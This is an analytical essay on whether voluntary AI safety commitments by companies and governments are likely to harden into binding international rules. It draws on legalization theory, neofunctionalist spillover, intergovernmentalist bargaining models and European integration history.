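# Do voluntary AI safety commitments lead to binding international rules?

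## The question and the terms it needs

Since 2023, the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have publicly promised governments that they will test their models for dangerous capabilities, guard them against theft and say in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable. Governments have also made promises to one another at summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. According to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" on AI in 2024, but no comprehensive global framework for carrying them out.

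Binding rules between states are much scarcer. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) review the main international instruments in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and find only one treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's page on the convention listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Binding law is also the exception within countries. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found only 22 percent of the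 provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in binding law.

The gap matters because firms in the United States and China build most of the strongest AI models, while the risks are worldwide. Governments elsewhere cannot license the developers, so they have to rely largely on what the companies promise or on what those two countries will accept.

Plans for a treaty often assume that promises can develop into law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, has countries start with voluntary disclosure, then make structured commitments with verified limits, and finally reach a formal agreement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) suggests more cautiously that the voluntary code of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, may serve as the basis for a global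 agreement. Others doubt that promises will lead to a treaty. In the forecasts that Schwab and colleagues review, Hodes (2026) expects voluntary commitments to harden in practice, through shared assessments, converging standards and market expectations that work like regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), at the London institute Chatham House, think that rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and that serious coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Even Hodes's path need not end in a treaty, so whether promises lead to binding rules depends a good deal on what counts as a binding rule.

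### Obligation, precision and delegation

The usual method for deciding this comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which proposes grading institutions on three dimensions. The paper drops the idea that law requires a sovereign who can enforce it, since almost no international institution would pass that test.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others may judge the actor's conduct under international law, and often under domestic law too. Precision is the degree to which a rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which the parties have authorized third parties, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

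Each of these can be high or low regardless of the other two, though they interact. A vague rule such as "do not drive recklessly" works well enough in a country with courts, because judges fill in its meaning case by case. Between states there is usually no such court, so the states that a vague norm should restrain interpret it themselves. Precision therefore matters more in international law than in domestic law.

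The three dimensions deliberately exclude compliance, because a company may fully keep a voluntary promise and a state may break a treaty. They also exclude content, because a non-binding declaration and a binding treaty can have identical wording.

Obligation adds legal consequences for breaking an agreement. If a state breaks a binding agreement, an injured state may make a legal claim, demand reparation and withhold benefits in proportion to the injury, and the offender cannot use its own domestic law to justify the breach. If a state breaks a non-binding agreement, the others may object and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that it would take more research to show whether this difference changes behaviour much where no third party supervises. Their evidence that it does was indirect. States take great care over whether an agreement binds them, which suggests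 that they believe it matters.

Four terms get fairly exact meanings from this.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or treaty body can enforce. It creates little legal obligation and delegates little authority to third parties, but its terms can still be precise.

Soft law is a wider category that covers agreed norms without legal obligation, and also legally binding norms that are too vague or unsupervised to constrain much. Many lawyers define it more narrowly; Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, counts only non-binding norms, principles and guidelines. The Council of Europe convention is hard law by Pasqua's definition but partly soft by the wider one. Its parties agree to carry out its principles through domestic law, and they may choose how to apply them to private companies. On the three dimensions, it would rate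 high for obligation once in force and rather low for precision.

A binding international constraint is a rule that states owe one another under international law and that limits what they or their companies may do with AI. It needs high obligation, and enough precision for one state to tell whether another has broken it. Delegation helps but is not essential. The definition includes "limits" because many binding treaties oblige their parties only to "consult" or "negotiate".

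Hardening is the change of a soft norm into a binding one in national, EU or international law. For example, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, but the later International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights turned much of it into legal duties and set up modest institutions to oversee them. Soft norms do not always harden. Abbott and colleagues took no position on whether legalisation tends to increase. They noted that the whaling regime had stayed about as legalised as before, while the exchange rate regime had become less legalised when states let their currencies float.

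### A pledge and a treaty, graded

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024, look strict at first. The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below certain thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents).

Obligation is nonetheless low. The companies call the commitments voluntary and reserve the right to change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Precision is low to moderate. One item, the duty to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, is exact. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could set quite different thresholds and both comply. Delegation is low. Companies are to explain how, "if at all",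 outsiders take part in checking them, and nobody has authority to rule that a company has broken its promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise finds that company pledges in general provide no forum where laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

Abbott and colleagues describe the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear weapons tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water as legally binding and quite precise, but with almost no delegation of legal authority. They give the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union the same grades, which are high for obligation, high for precision and low for delegation.

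The Seoul pledge and the test ban both lack a referee, but they differ in obligation and precision. A state can still leave a treaty with high obligation. The test ban lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", and most later arms control agreements repeat the clause. It is generous, but a state that uses it has to claim that its supreme interests are at stake, whereas a company that loosens its safety framework only has to post an update.

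### Four steps that people run together

Talk of AI commitments "becoming law" tends to merge four acts by different actors.

1. A company promises. Seven did so at the White House in July 2023, as the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records.
2. A state makes the promise law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 belongs here, and so does the EU's AI Act of 2024. The EU is an international organisation, but towards AI companies it acts as a legislature for its own market: firms that sell there owe it duties, and the United States and China owe it none.
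3. States promise one another. At Seoul the leaders of ten countries and the EU met to "affirm our common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue", in the words of the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
4. States bind one another. The Council of Europe convention will do this for its parties once it enters into force.

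The numbers are for reference, and one act does not have to follow another. States can conclude a treaty on a subject no company has made a pledge about, and a parliament can legislate without a prior summit.

Pasqua's argument that soft law on AI is "bridging toward hard law" shows how easily the steps can be confused. His two main examples are the EU's AI Act, which took up ideas from ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, and the Council of Europe convention, which grew out of several years of consultation and non-binding preparatory papers. Soft law did harden in both cases, but the AI Act is domestic law on the scheme above and the convention is a treaty, so they are evidence for different claims. In both cases public bodies wrote the soft text, whereas most hopes about frontier AI begin with companies' promises.

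Turning voluntary commitments into national law doesn't count as turning them into binding international rules, partly because the duties run between different parties. Under a national statute a company has duties to its government, while under a treaty a government has duties to other governments. Only a treaty gives Japan, for example, a legal complaint if the United States relaxes its rules.

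A state can therefore undo its own law without wronging anyone abroad. In January 2025 Executive Order 14179 revoked the previous US administration's federal AI safety requirements, and no other state had a legal claim against the United States. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. If they had owed those rules to treaty partners, either government would have had to get its partners' consent, use a withdrawal clause or break the treaty.

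The two kinds of law are also made differently. A legislature can pass a law over the objections of companies and the members who side with them. International rules mostly bind only the states that consent to them, so a state that expects to lose from a rule can stay out. A majority for a rule in Sacramento or Brussels is therefore weak evidence of whether Washington and Beijing would agree with each other to be bound by it.

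A large market might export its law without a treaty if developers will not build a separate model for Europe. The literature that Schwab and colleagues survey is divided on this. Christoph (2026) argues that a firm can sell an identical model everywhere and supply the full paperwork only to European customers, at little extra cost. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so firms that sign will in effect follow them worldwide. If Iradukunda is right, national law may achieve much of what a treaty would in practice, though one jurisdiction could still change that law alone.

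National law can still make a treaty easier. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the principles to private companies through the AI Act, so it promised abroad roughly what it already required at home. Such promises are easiest for governments that have already legislated, but the governments whose consent matters most for frontier AI are those of the countries where the developers are based.

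### The main instruments, 2023 to 2026

Most of the international entries below come from Darapaneni and colleagues, and most of the American ones from Pasqua.

- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- September 2023: The US government issues a further text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).
- September 2023: Canada publishes a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI.
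- 30 October 2023: The G7 publishes the Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct, with eleven commitments for developers.
- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 3 May 2024: The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revises its 2019 Recommendation on AI.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments; government leaders adopt the Seoul Declaration.
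- 13 June 2024: The EU adopts the AI Act.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- 22 September 2024: UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- 23 January 2025: The US president signs Executive Order 14179.
- February 2025: France hosts the Paris summit; the OECD starts a reporting framework for the G7 code.
- 26 August 2025: The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
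- September 2025: California enacts the Transparency in Frontier AI Act.
- 11 December 2025: The US president signs an order against state AI laws.
- February 2026: India hosts the New Delhi summit, which produces the New Delhi Declaration.
- 15 May 2026: The EU ratifies the Council of Europe convention.
- July 2026: The EU defers the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.
- 2 August 2026: The AI Act's rules on AI models become enforceable, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

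### Four views of what comes next

Four scholarly views bear on whether the voluntary entries in this list will lead to binding ones. Neofunctionalism, which the political scientist Ernst Haas began in the 1950s, holds that cooperation on one task creates pressure for more cooperation and stronger common bodies, a process called spillover. Intergovernmentalism holds that governments control how far cooperation goes and deepen it only when their own interests favour it. A third view is that states deliberately choose soft law so they can learn and bargain before deciding whether to bind themselves. The fourth is that voluntary pledges displace law, because a government that can point to a promise feels less need for a statute or treaty.

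## The view that cooperation spreads by itself: spillover theory

In 1952 Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany opened a common market for coal and steel and put a new body, the High Authority, in charge of it. By 1958 the same six countries had also set up Euratom, for nuclear energy, and the European Economic Community (EEC), which was to merge their economies more generally. According to *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005), none of the major realists of the day, who explained world politics by the power of states, believed that European unification could succeed.

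Haas explained spillover without assuming that governments wanted a political union. *International Integration*, a 1960s encyclopedia article by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues, describes how states give a common body a limited task, find that they cannot achieve the task's aims without related tasks, and so hand those over too. Firms, parties and officials blame disappointing results on the body's weak powers and ask for stronger ones. They need not agree on where this leads, since each may only want to get the most out of the arrangement.

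Spillover theory appeals to people who hope that AI safety pledges will become law. If Haas was right, governments that would refuse a treaty today might still reach one in small steps.

In 1958, Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre with jurisdiction over the old states. Leon Lindberg, who studied the EEC, left out the loyalties in 1963 and named no end point for the process. Lindberg's version is enough for AI, because a state can accept binding rules without its citizens feeling any loyalty to a global AI agency.

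### Three kinds of spillover

*Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) divides the argument into functional, political and cultivated spillover. Later scholars gave these labels to ideas already present in Haas and Lindberg.

Functional spillover arises because some tasks depend on each other so closely that governments cannot run one jointly while each keeps control of the other. For example, a common market in coal and steel would not work properly if each country kept its own transport policy, because the industries had to move raw materials across borders. So governments that wanted the market to succeed had a reason to cooperate on transport too. Haas also traced Euratom partly to the Coal and Steel Community's inability to solve a European fuel crisis.

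*Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) describes a more recent example, the path from monetary union to banking union. Under the Maastricht Treaty, countries that adopted the euro gave up their own monetary policy, but they created no common insurance for a member in a slump. After the financial crisis of 2008, Greece came close to bankruptcy, which put the euro at risk. Governments had invested too much in the euro to abandon it easily, so they agreed to measures they had previously rejected. One of these was banking union, which put the European Central Bank in charge of supervising the largest banks.

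Pressure of this kind works only if decision-makers believe in it and care about the original goal. They may believe in it too readily. When EU governments decided to abolish checks at their shared borders, they accepted that they would also need common visa and asylum policies, although the borders had always been rather porous and ending the checks arguably changed less than they supposed. Decision-makers may also foresee the next step and refuse the first. In the talks that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997, some governments saw the benefits of letting the EU negotiate on trade in services for all of them, but turned the proposal down because they feared it would force them to liberalise services at home and give the Commission, the EU's executive, an indirect way to encroach on their powers.

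Political spillover works through people who find they can get more from the common body than from their own government. Haas concentrated on interest groups and parties. Once coal and steel had common rules, industrialists, dealers and trade unions wanted to bring related sectors under them, and they formed associations with their counterparts abroad. Socialist and free-trade parties both saw a chance to carry out programmes that had stalled at home. Lindberg paid more attention to officials. The EEC's committees brought thousands of national civil servants into regular contact with each other and with the Commission, and he expected them to get used to looking for joint solutions. Niemann and Schmitter add that this takes time and tends to fail where members distrust one another or the issue becomes politically controversial.

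The strongest evidence of business pressure comes from the 1992 programme, the plan to complete the EU's single market by the end of that year. The European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of leaders of large companies, pressed for it. Firms could see that one set of rules would suit them better than twelve, and foreign competition added urgency. A cross-border community of central bankers also seems to have helped frame the debate on monetary union at Maastricht. During the euro crisis, however, domestic politics mostly pushed against integration. Nationalist parties presented the crisis as a contest between nations, and Hooghe and Marks think that fear of these parties made the response later and weaker than it should have been.

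Cultivated spillover comes from the common body's own staff, who gain from a larger mandate. Haas thought that governments bargaining alone tend to settle on whatever the least willing of them will accept, and that a mediator with some authority of its own can do better by arranging packages in which each government concedes on one issue and gains on another. He saw the High Authority, and later the Commission, in this role. The Commission was already in place to promote the single market and then monetary union. The European Central Bank played a similar part in the euro crisis. In 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the currency, and the bank came out of the crisis with more power.

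The staff do not always succeed. Niemann and Schmitter find that the Commission does best when it is united, is backed by interest groups and a powerful member state, and knows when to stop. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, had been harder on the theory in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002), where he conceded that the Commission filled the activist role only sporadically and that a good deal depended on who its president was.

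These European cases can also be explained in other ways. Intergovernmentalists see the rescue of the euro as a series of minimal deals, largely on the terms of the northern states, which needed an agreement least. Hooghe and Marks treat the two accounts as complementary. Bargaining explains the particular deals, but spillover better explains why governments had to bargain at all, since they had created the incomplete monetary union themselves.

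### The conditions, and a crisis that the theory did not predict

In 1958 Haas thought of spillover as more or less automatic, and he wrongly predicted a European political community before the end of the EEC's twelve-year transitional period. In the later encyclopedia article he wrote that there was "nothing inevitable in it". Politicians who discover that a common body has grown stronger than they intended may like the result and promote it on purpose, or they may blame their original aims and revise them, which stops the process. Haas saw little reason to think the second response less likely.

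He and Schmitter also worked out in 1964 what the process needs. *Patterns and Catalysts in Regional Integration* (1965) lists their nine conditions in three groups:

- Background conditions: the size of the member states, the rate of transactions between them, their pluralism (how far independent groups can organise and press their interests), and how well the aims of their elites fit together.
- Conditions at the time of union: the governments' purposes and the powers they give the union.
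- Conditions during the process: the style of decision-making, the rate of transactions after union, and the governments' ability to adapt.

Spillover also depends on the task. According to Haas and colleagues, the ideal task bears closely on economic welfare and is quite specific, yet governments cannot complete it without granting new powers. Uniform road signs are specific but too trivial to lead to further cooperation. Cooperation on defence and armaments spreads less readily than cooperation on common markets, and organisations whose members differ widely in power and wealth are seldom a good setting for spillover.

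The EEC met most of these conditions and stalled anyway. In 1965 the Commission proposed a way of paying for the common farm policy that would also have given it revenue of its own. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected to this and to the coming use of majority voting, and withdrew his ministers from the Council, where the member governments take decisions. This "empty chair" crisis lasted until January 1966 and effectively paralysed the Community. It strengthened the case of critics such as Stanley Hoffmann, who had been arguing that neofunctionalists underrated nationalism. Later neofunctionalists replied, correctly, that the EU's tasks and authority still grew in the longer run.

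Schmitter responded by allowing for more outcomes. He distinguished a common body's scope (the range of issues its members handle jointly) from its level (its authority to decide them). In a crisis, members may raise or lower either. *European Integration* (1973), a review essay, reproduces his list of seven options. The table sets them out for an imaginary network of governments that test AI models together.

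| Outcome | Scope | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Grows | Grows | The network starts to investigate accidents and gains a right of access to models |
| Spill-around | Grows | Stays the same | Governments open more AI forums, none of which can compel anyone |
| Build-up | Stays the same | Grows | The network still only tests models, but developers must now let it in |
| Retrenchment | Shrinks | Grows | The network gives up everything except tests for biological weapons risk, where it can now block a release |
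| Muddling about | Grows | Shrinks | The network discusses more subjects while governments stop acting on its findings |
| Spillback | Shrinks | Shrinks | Members cut the network's tasks and powers, or leave |
| Encapsulation | Barely changes | Barely changes | The network goes on publishing joint tests much as before |

Only spillover, build-up and retrenchment bring a network of this kind closer to binding rules, but Schmitter thought the usual outcome was encapsulation. Hundreds and perhaps thousands of international bodies perform a modest service, satisfy a circle of clients and never grow into anything else.

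He also thought that moderate dissatisfaction could get a body out of this state. Members who think they are getting a fair return will leave the arrangement alone, while moderately dissatisfied members may push it into new areas or give it more power, and very dissatisfied ones withdraw. If he is right, a voluntary AI commitment that works well enough for everyone would probably stay voluntary, and a somewhat disappointing one would be more likely to become law.

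With seven possible outcomes, the revised theory can fit nearly any result, and Andrew Moravcsik, a leading intergovernmentalist, complained that it had become indeterminate. Haas himself went further in 1975, when he published a book called *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Growth had slowed, governments had become defensive, and he had come to think that scholars should study interdependence among states in general rather than regional unions.

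The single market of the 1980s then revived interest in the theory. In the late 1990s Wayne Sandholtz and Alec Stone Sweet produced a version that relies less on loyalties and more on trade. As people and firms do more business across borders, they want common rules, since firms prefer one set of rules to fifteen, and the EU's institutions supply them. Firms then test the limits of those rules before the EU's judges, whose rulings make the rules more precise and move them further from what the governments had intended. More power moves to the EU in fields where people demand common rules more strongly. Haas called his theory obsolescent again in 2001, but in a new introduction to his 1958 book, published in 2004, he called it "no longer obsolescent".

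### What spillover in AI would look like

Joint testing is probably the best starting point for functional spillover in AI. Suppose several governments agree to test frontier models together for dangerous capabilities. To compare their results, they would need to agree on standards of measurement. The results would be of little use if developers gave access late, or only to a weaker version, so the testers would want a right to examine models before release. Developers could reasonably refuse to open their models to several foreign governments without protection against theft and leaks, so the governments would also need common security rules. Each step serves the aim of the original agreement, but the arrangement stops being voluntary once testers have a right of access.

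Testing fits Haas's description of a promising task fairly well, because it is specific and hard to do properly without new powers. The Seoul Declaration's promise to foster cooperation and dialogue fits poorly, because it assigns nobody a task specific enough that a failure could be traced to a lack of authority.

The part of the Commission is harder to fill. It calls for permanent staff who work for the common body, can put proposals to governments and have something to gain when the body grows. There are a few candidates:

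- The AI safety institutes have the technical knowledge, but each belongs to a government. Their network resembles Lindberg's committees of national officials more than it resembles the Commission, so it might change how officials think without having an agenda of its own.
- The OECD has an international secretariat, and it already runs the reporting framework for the G7 code of conduct. China is not a member, however, and the companies that report do so by choice.
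- The UN's scientific panel covers the whole world, but it exists to assess evidence and not to broker agreements.
- The European Commission has the staff, the powers and a long habit of using them, but it can make rules only for the EU.

The European Commission might still influence rules abroad. Schmitter predicted that states that integrate will end up adopting common policies towards outsiders, whatever they first intended. The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2026 fits this prediction, since the EU had already regulated AI in its own market. So spillover inside Europe may produce some treaty commitments outside it, but it gives the United States and China no obvious reason to join them.

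The firms with most reason to want common rules are those that sell the same model in many countries and face different legal duties in each. Developers that already spend heavily on safety may also want their competitors to bear the same cost. But the firms behind the 1992 programme were choosing between one set of binding rules and twelve. Frontier developers in many countries face no binding rules at all, and a firm that prefers one rulebook to twelve may well prefer to have none. Firms' interest in common rules also depends on how much the differences between countries cost them. If Christoph is right that European rules cost developers little beyond some paperwork, a global rulebook would save them little.

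The theory gives national laws a larger role than company pledges in creating business demand for an international rule. As more countries pass different laws, complying with all of them costs more, and a common standard becomes more attractive. But firms may find it easier to ask their own government for a single national law, which would spare them from differing state laws at home without binding anyone abroad.

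### Four predictions

Ruggie and colleagues report that Haas doubted scholars could test theories of this kind and discard the worse ones. Schmitter believed his version could be falsified, and the theory does yield rough predictions for AI.

1. Shared tasks multiply. Bodies that begin with one job, such as testing, take on others because they cannot do the first job well without them. New forums with no connection to the shortcomings of the old ones would be spill-around at best.
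2. Shared bodies gain authority. Governments let a common body demand access to a model, for example, or rule that a company has broken its promise. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, delegation rises and obligation with it.
3. Firms lobby for common rules. Developers form cross-border associations and ask for international rules, even when they could get a uniform law at home.
4. Reversal grows costly. Governments that leave a shared arrangement, or strip it of powers, lose more by doing so as time passes, and fewer of them try.

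How much an exit counts against the fourth prediction depends on when it happens. Schmitter thought that retreat is easiest at the beginning, when members have invested little and few people depend on the common body. A government leaving an AI body in the body's second or third year is therefore only weak evidence against the theory. Repeated and painless exits after ten years would be strong evidence against it.

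Timing also distinguishes spillover from rival theories. Schmitter would not count a change as a functional consequence if members strengthened a body without any earlier strain or disappointment in its work. So if spillover is the cause in AI, testers should find that they cannot do their job, and they or the firms should say so, before governments give a shared body more power. If the body gains authority because a new president wants a deal with Beijing, prediction 2 comes true, but intergovernmentalism explains it better.

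The four also differ in how strongly they suggest that binding rules are on their way. Governments give up little when they add tasks to an AI forum, so longer agendas and more working groups are weak evidence. Gains in authority are much better evidence.

### Whether the theory can travel

Haas raised this question himself in an article also titled *International Integration* (1961), where he asked whether methods developed in Luxembourg and Brussels could be used in Accra, Bangkok or the United Nations. Mattli, who reviewed Haas's work on regions outside Europe, thinks several of his insights apply well there, but the record of the attempts is less encouraging. Schmitter studied two Latin American trade arrangements in the 1960s and concluded that conditions there were too weak to generate much momentum. He saw no reason to expect more recent efforts in Africa to turn out differently.

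He also listed the conditions that had favoured integration in Western Europe. All the members were democracies, and their citizens could organise freely across borders. The benefits of integration were widely spread and shifted over time. Another organisation, in practice NATO, handled external security. Frontier AI differs on each count. China is not a democracy and limits independent organisation. A few firms in two countries would bear most of the restrictions. Security is a large part of why governments care about AI.

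The European Court of Justice established that Community law takes precedence over national law, and Schmitter admits that neofunctionalists paid too little attention to the court. In his view, its influence rested on a common legal profession and on respect for the rule of law inside the member states. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet treat judges as essential to the process because they turn disputes into more precise rules. No international court has this role for AI.

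Global technical bodies are probably a closer comparison for a testing network than the EEC. Wolfram Hanreider, in the section on global integration in the encyclopedia article by Haas and colleagues, finds that the Universal Postal Union and the International Labour Organisation work. But their technical and specialised character keeps them apart from political questions, he finds, so little spills over. A testing network could easily end up the same way.

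A more basic difficulty is that European integration began with a treaty. The Coal and Steel Community's High Authority had binding powers from the outset. Haas and Lindberg were explaining how states that had already bound themselves on one subject came to bind themselves on others, not how promises become obligations. Schmitter says openly that his model is a very poor predictor of how integration starts. Functional pressure can arise without a treaty, since testers who lack access to a model have the same problem whatever the legal status of their agreement. But in Europe, somebody had the power and the motive to turn that pressure into a rule.

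Haas allowed for an exception. States with little in common usually cooperate only minimally, but he thought a sudden sense of common danger might lead them to do more. His example from security was NATO. Its members responded to their military weakness during the Korean War by building joint commands, which the alliance's founders had not planned. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House expect a cross-border AI crisis to have a similar effect. But NATO's members already had a treaty and feared the same adversary, while the United States and China would each have to accept limits alongside the rival it fears most.

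## The view that governments decide: intergovernmentalism

The empty chair crisis of 1965 showed that one government could stop integration, which spillover theorists had expected to carry governments along. Stanley Hoffmann, a political scientist at Harvard, drew a general lesson from the crisis in *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966). He argued that states cooperate willingly on trade and farming but keep control of foreign policy, defence and the use of force, which he called high politics, so integration halts when it reaches these subjects.

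### Hoffmann's limit

Hoffmann described a race between two logics, integration and diversity. Under the logic of integration, governments cooperate without settling what the cooperation is for. Vagueness helps because each government expects to lose on some items and gain more on others, and each hopes its own view will prevail in the end. This works for tariffs, because a country that loses on steel can make up the loss on wheat. The logic of diversity applies to vital interests. A government will not accept a loss on defence in return for gains on something less important. On such matters, Hoffmann wrote, "nobody wants to be fooled", and a government would rather rely on itself than trust an untested common process.

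Supporters of integration hoped that governments would give up sovereignty gradually, like eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments grow more watchful as the leaves disappear. If so, success in easy areas brings governments closer to the subjects on which they won't yield.

He also thought that large states would tire of common bodies sooner than small ones. Small states do badly in ordinary diplomacy, so they gain a good deal from officials who stand above national governments, while large states can usually get what they want through diplomacy. The authority of common bodies therefore stays "limited, conditional, dependent, and reversible".

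AI falls on both sides of Hoffmann's line. Labelling, consumer safety and technical standards resemble the trade questions on which he expected cooperation to work. But the most capable models also affect cyberattack, weapons and military advantage, where he would expect governments to stop cooperating. The two states that matter most also have the least to gain from a common body.

European states have cooperated more on high politics since 1966, however. About twenty EU states now share a central bank, and *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe* (Moravcsik, 2018) lists defence, foreign policy and policing among the areas where cooperation has advanced since 1992. States can also make binding agreements on high politics, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their arms control treaties, which concerned the most vital interests of both. Those treaties delegated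 very little authority, though, so Hoffmann's argument is probably best read as a warning about handing authority to common bodies, and is weaker as a reason to expect no treaty at all.

### Moravcsik's three steps

Andrew Moravcsik replaced the fixed line with liberal intergovernmentalism, a theory of when governments agree. He divides any major agreement into three steps and explains each separately.

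1. **Preferences.** Governments want to stay in office, so they take up the aims of the domestic groups with most at stake in the particular issue. In the EU these have often been producers, but taxpayers, regulators and non-economic aims such as security can count too.
2. **Bargaining.** The government that needs a deal least has the most power over its terms, because it can credibly walk away. The others have to buy its consent with concessions. Moravcsik calls this asymmetrical interdependence. He thinks that mediators such as the European Commission rarely change the result, since governments already have the information they need.
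3. **Institutions.** Once governments have a deal, they consider whether their partners will keep it. If nobody gains by deviating, a forum for sharing information is enough. If each would gain by cheating while the others comply, they have reason to give a common body some power over them.

In *Liberal Intergovernmentalism*, Moravcsik and Schimmelfennig work through the standard example, the Common Agricultural Policy of the 1960s. Farming employed about 25 percent of the French, 15 percent of Germans and 5 percent of Britons. France had a large surplus to export and wanted privileged access to the German market. German farmers could not compete at world prices and wanted high prices behind trade barriers. France wanted the policy more than Germany did, so it accepted terms that suited German farmers, including high support prices and long transition periods. President de Gaulle threatened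 to leave the Community if Germany refused, but he backed down when French farmers rebelled, because France would have lost too much by leaving.

The Commission had wanted a more liberal and more centralised policy, and got nearly the opposite. De Gaulle disliked supranational institutions, but he insisted on a common policy in Brussels because it would hold Germany to the bargain and secure the funding before Britain could join. So governments delegated authority to protect a deal they had already made, whereas in Haas's account the common body helps to produce the deal.

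Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive?*, dispute this history. They went back to the sources behind Moravcsik's main book, *The Choice for Europe* (1998), and concluded that his reading of them exaggerated economic motives, especially farming. Moravcsik himself found that geopolitics or ideology had an important secondary effect in about half of his fifteen cases, which covered five decisions in three countries. In at least three cases, the outcome might have been reversed without that effect.

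### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the bargaining step. Suppose states A, B and C are negotiating a common rule for frontier AI, and all three must agree. The scale of strictness starts at 0, which is the status quo of no common rule. A's ideal strictness is 2, B's is 5 and C's is 8. Each state prefers proposals closer to its own ideal.

The status quo and a strictness of 4 are both 2 points from A's ideal, so A accepts nothing above 4. B and C would both prefer a stricter rule, but either would take 4 over no rule. The strictest rule all three would accept is therefore 4.

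Where the deal falls below that ceiling depends on the bargaining model. Moravcsik at first assumed that states settle on the lowest common denominator, which here is A's ideal, 2. Koenig and Slapin (2006) note that EU treaty talks, which require unanimity, have often ended at the lowest common denominator. In 1998 Moravcsik switched to Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. For a strictness *x* between 2 and 4, A gains 4 − *x*, while B and C each gain *x*. The product *x*²(4 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 8/3, or about 2.7. So A concedes a little, but the deal is much closer to its ideal than to the others'.

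Now suppose that failure to agree leaves A another 2 points worse off, perhaps because a serious accident has made an unregulated race look dangerous. With no deal, A is now 4 points worse off than at its ideal, so it accepts anything up to 6. Its gain from a deal becomes 6 − *x*, and the predicted strictness rises to 4. A still prefers 2 and accepts a stricter rule only because having no deal is now worse for it.

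If C bears the extra cost instead, the ceiling stays at 4 and the predicted deal weakens slightly, to about 2.4, because C now needs an agreement more and bargains from a worse position. So being very anxious about AI risk does not in itself get a state a strict rule, and may get it a looser one.

In this framework, voluntary commitments become binding when the least willing state would lose more by refusing a binding rule than by accepting it. Years of meetings and pledges change A's ceiling only if they change its costs or what it wants. B and C can try to change A's costs by offering it a trade concession worth 2 points, which would also raise its ceiling to 6, or by making an agreement without A and denying it the benefits. Moravcsik finds both tactics in the EU's history. Exclusion would be harder to use against the United States or China, since the excluded state would still have its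 own AI developers.

European governments faced something like the two versions of the example within a few years of each other. During the euro crisis, failure to agree put the currency at risk, and governments accepted banking union. In the migration crisis of 2015, as Hooghe and Marks describe it, the states that received few refugees lost little from having no agreement, and even the end of passport-free travel would not have done much harm to economic growth. Several governments refused to carry out a scheme to relocate 160,000 refugees, although they had legally committed to it. The EU had decades of experience in cooperation in both cases, so the harm from failing to agree explains the difference better than experience does. However, two crises are limited evidence, and cooperation did increase after 2015 in the less visible work of monitoring borders and processing arrivals.

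### When voters take an interest

In Moravcsik's theory, governments respond mainly to organised groups. Hooghe and Marks think this fits the period up to about 1991, when leaders could make deals on Europe while most voters paid little attention. They set out their alternative, postfunctionalism, in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). It holds that people's views on who should govern depend on efficiency and on who gains, as the older theories say, but also on identity. Once an issue enters elections and referendums, parties can appeal to voters who see outside authority as a threat to their nation, and governments may then be unable to make deals they would benefit from.

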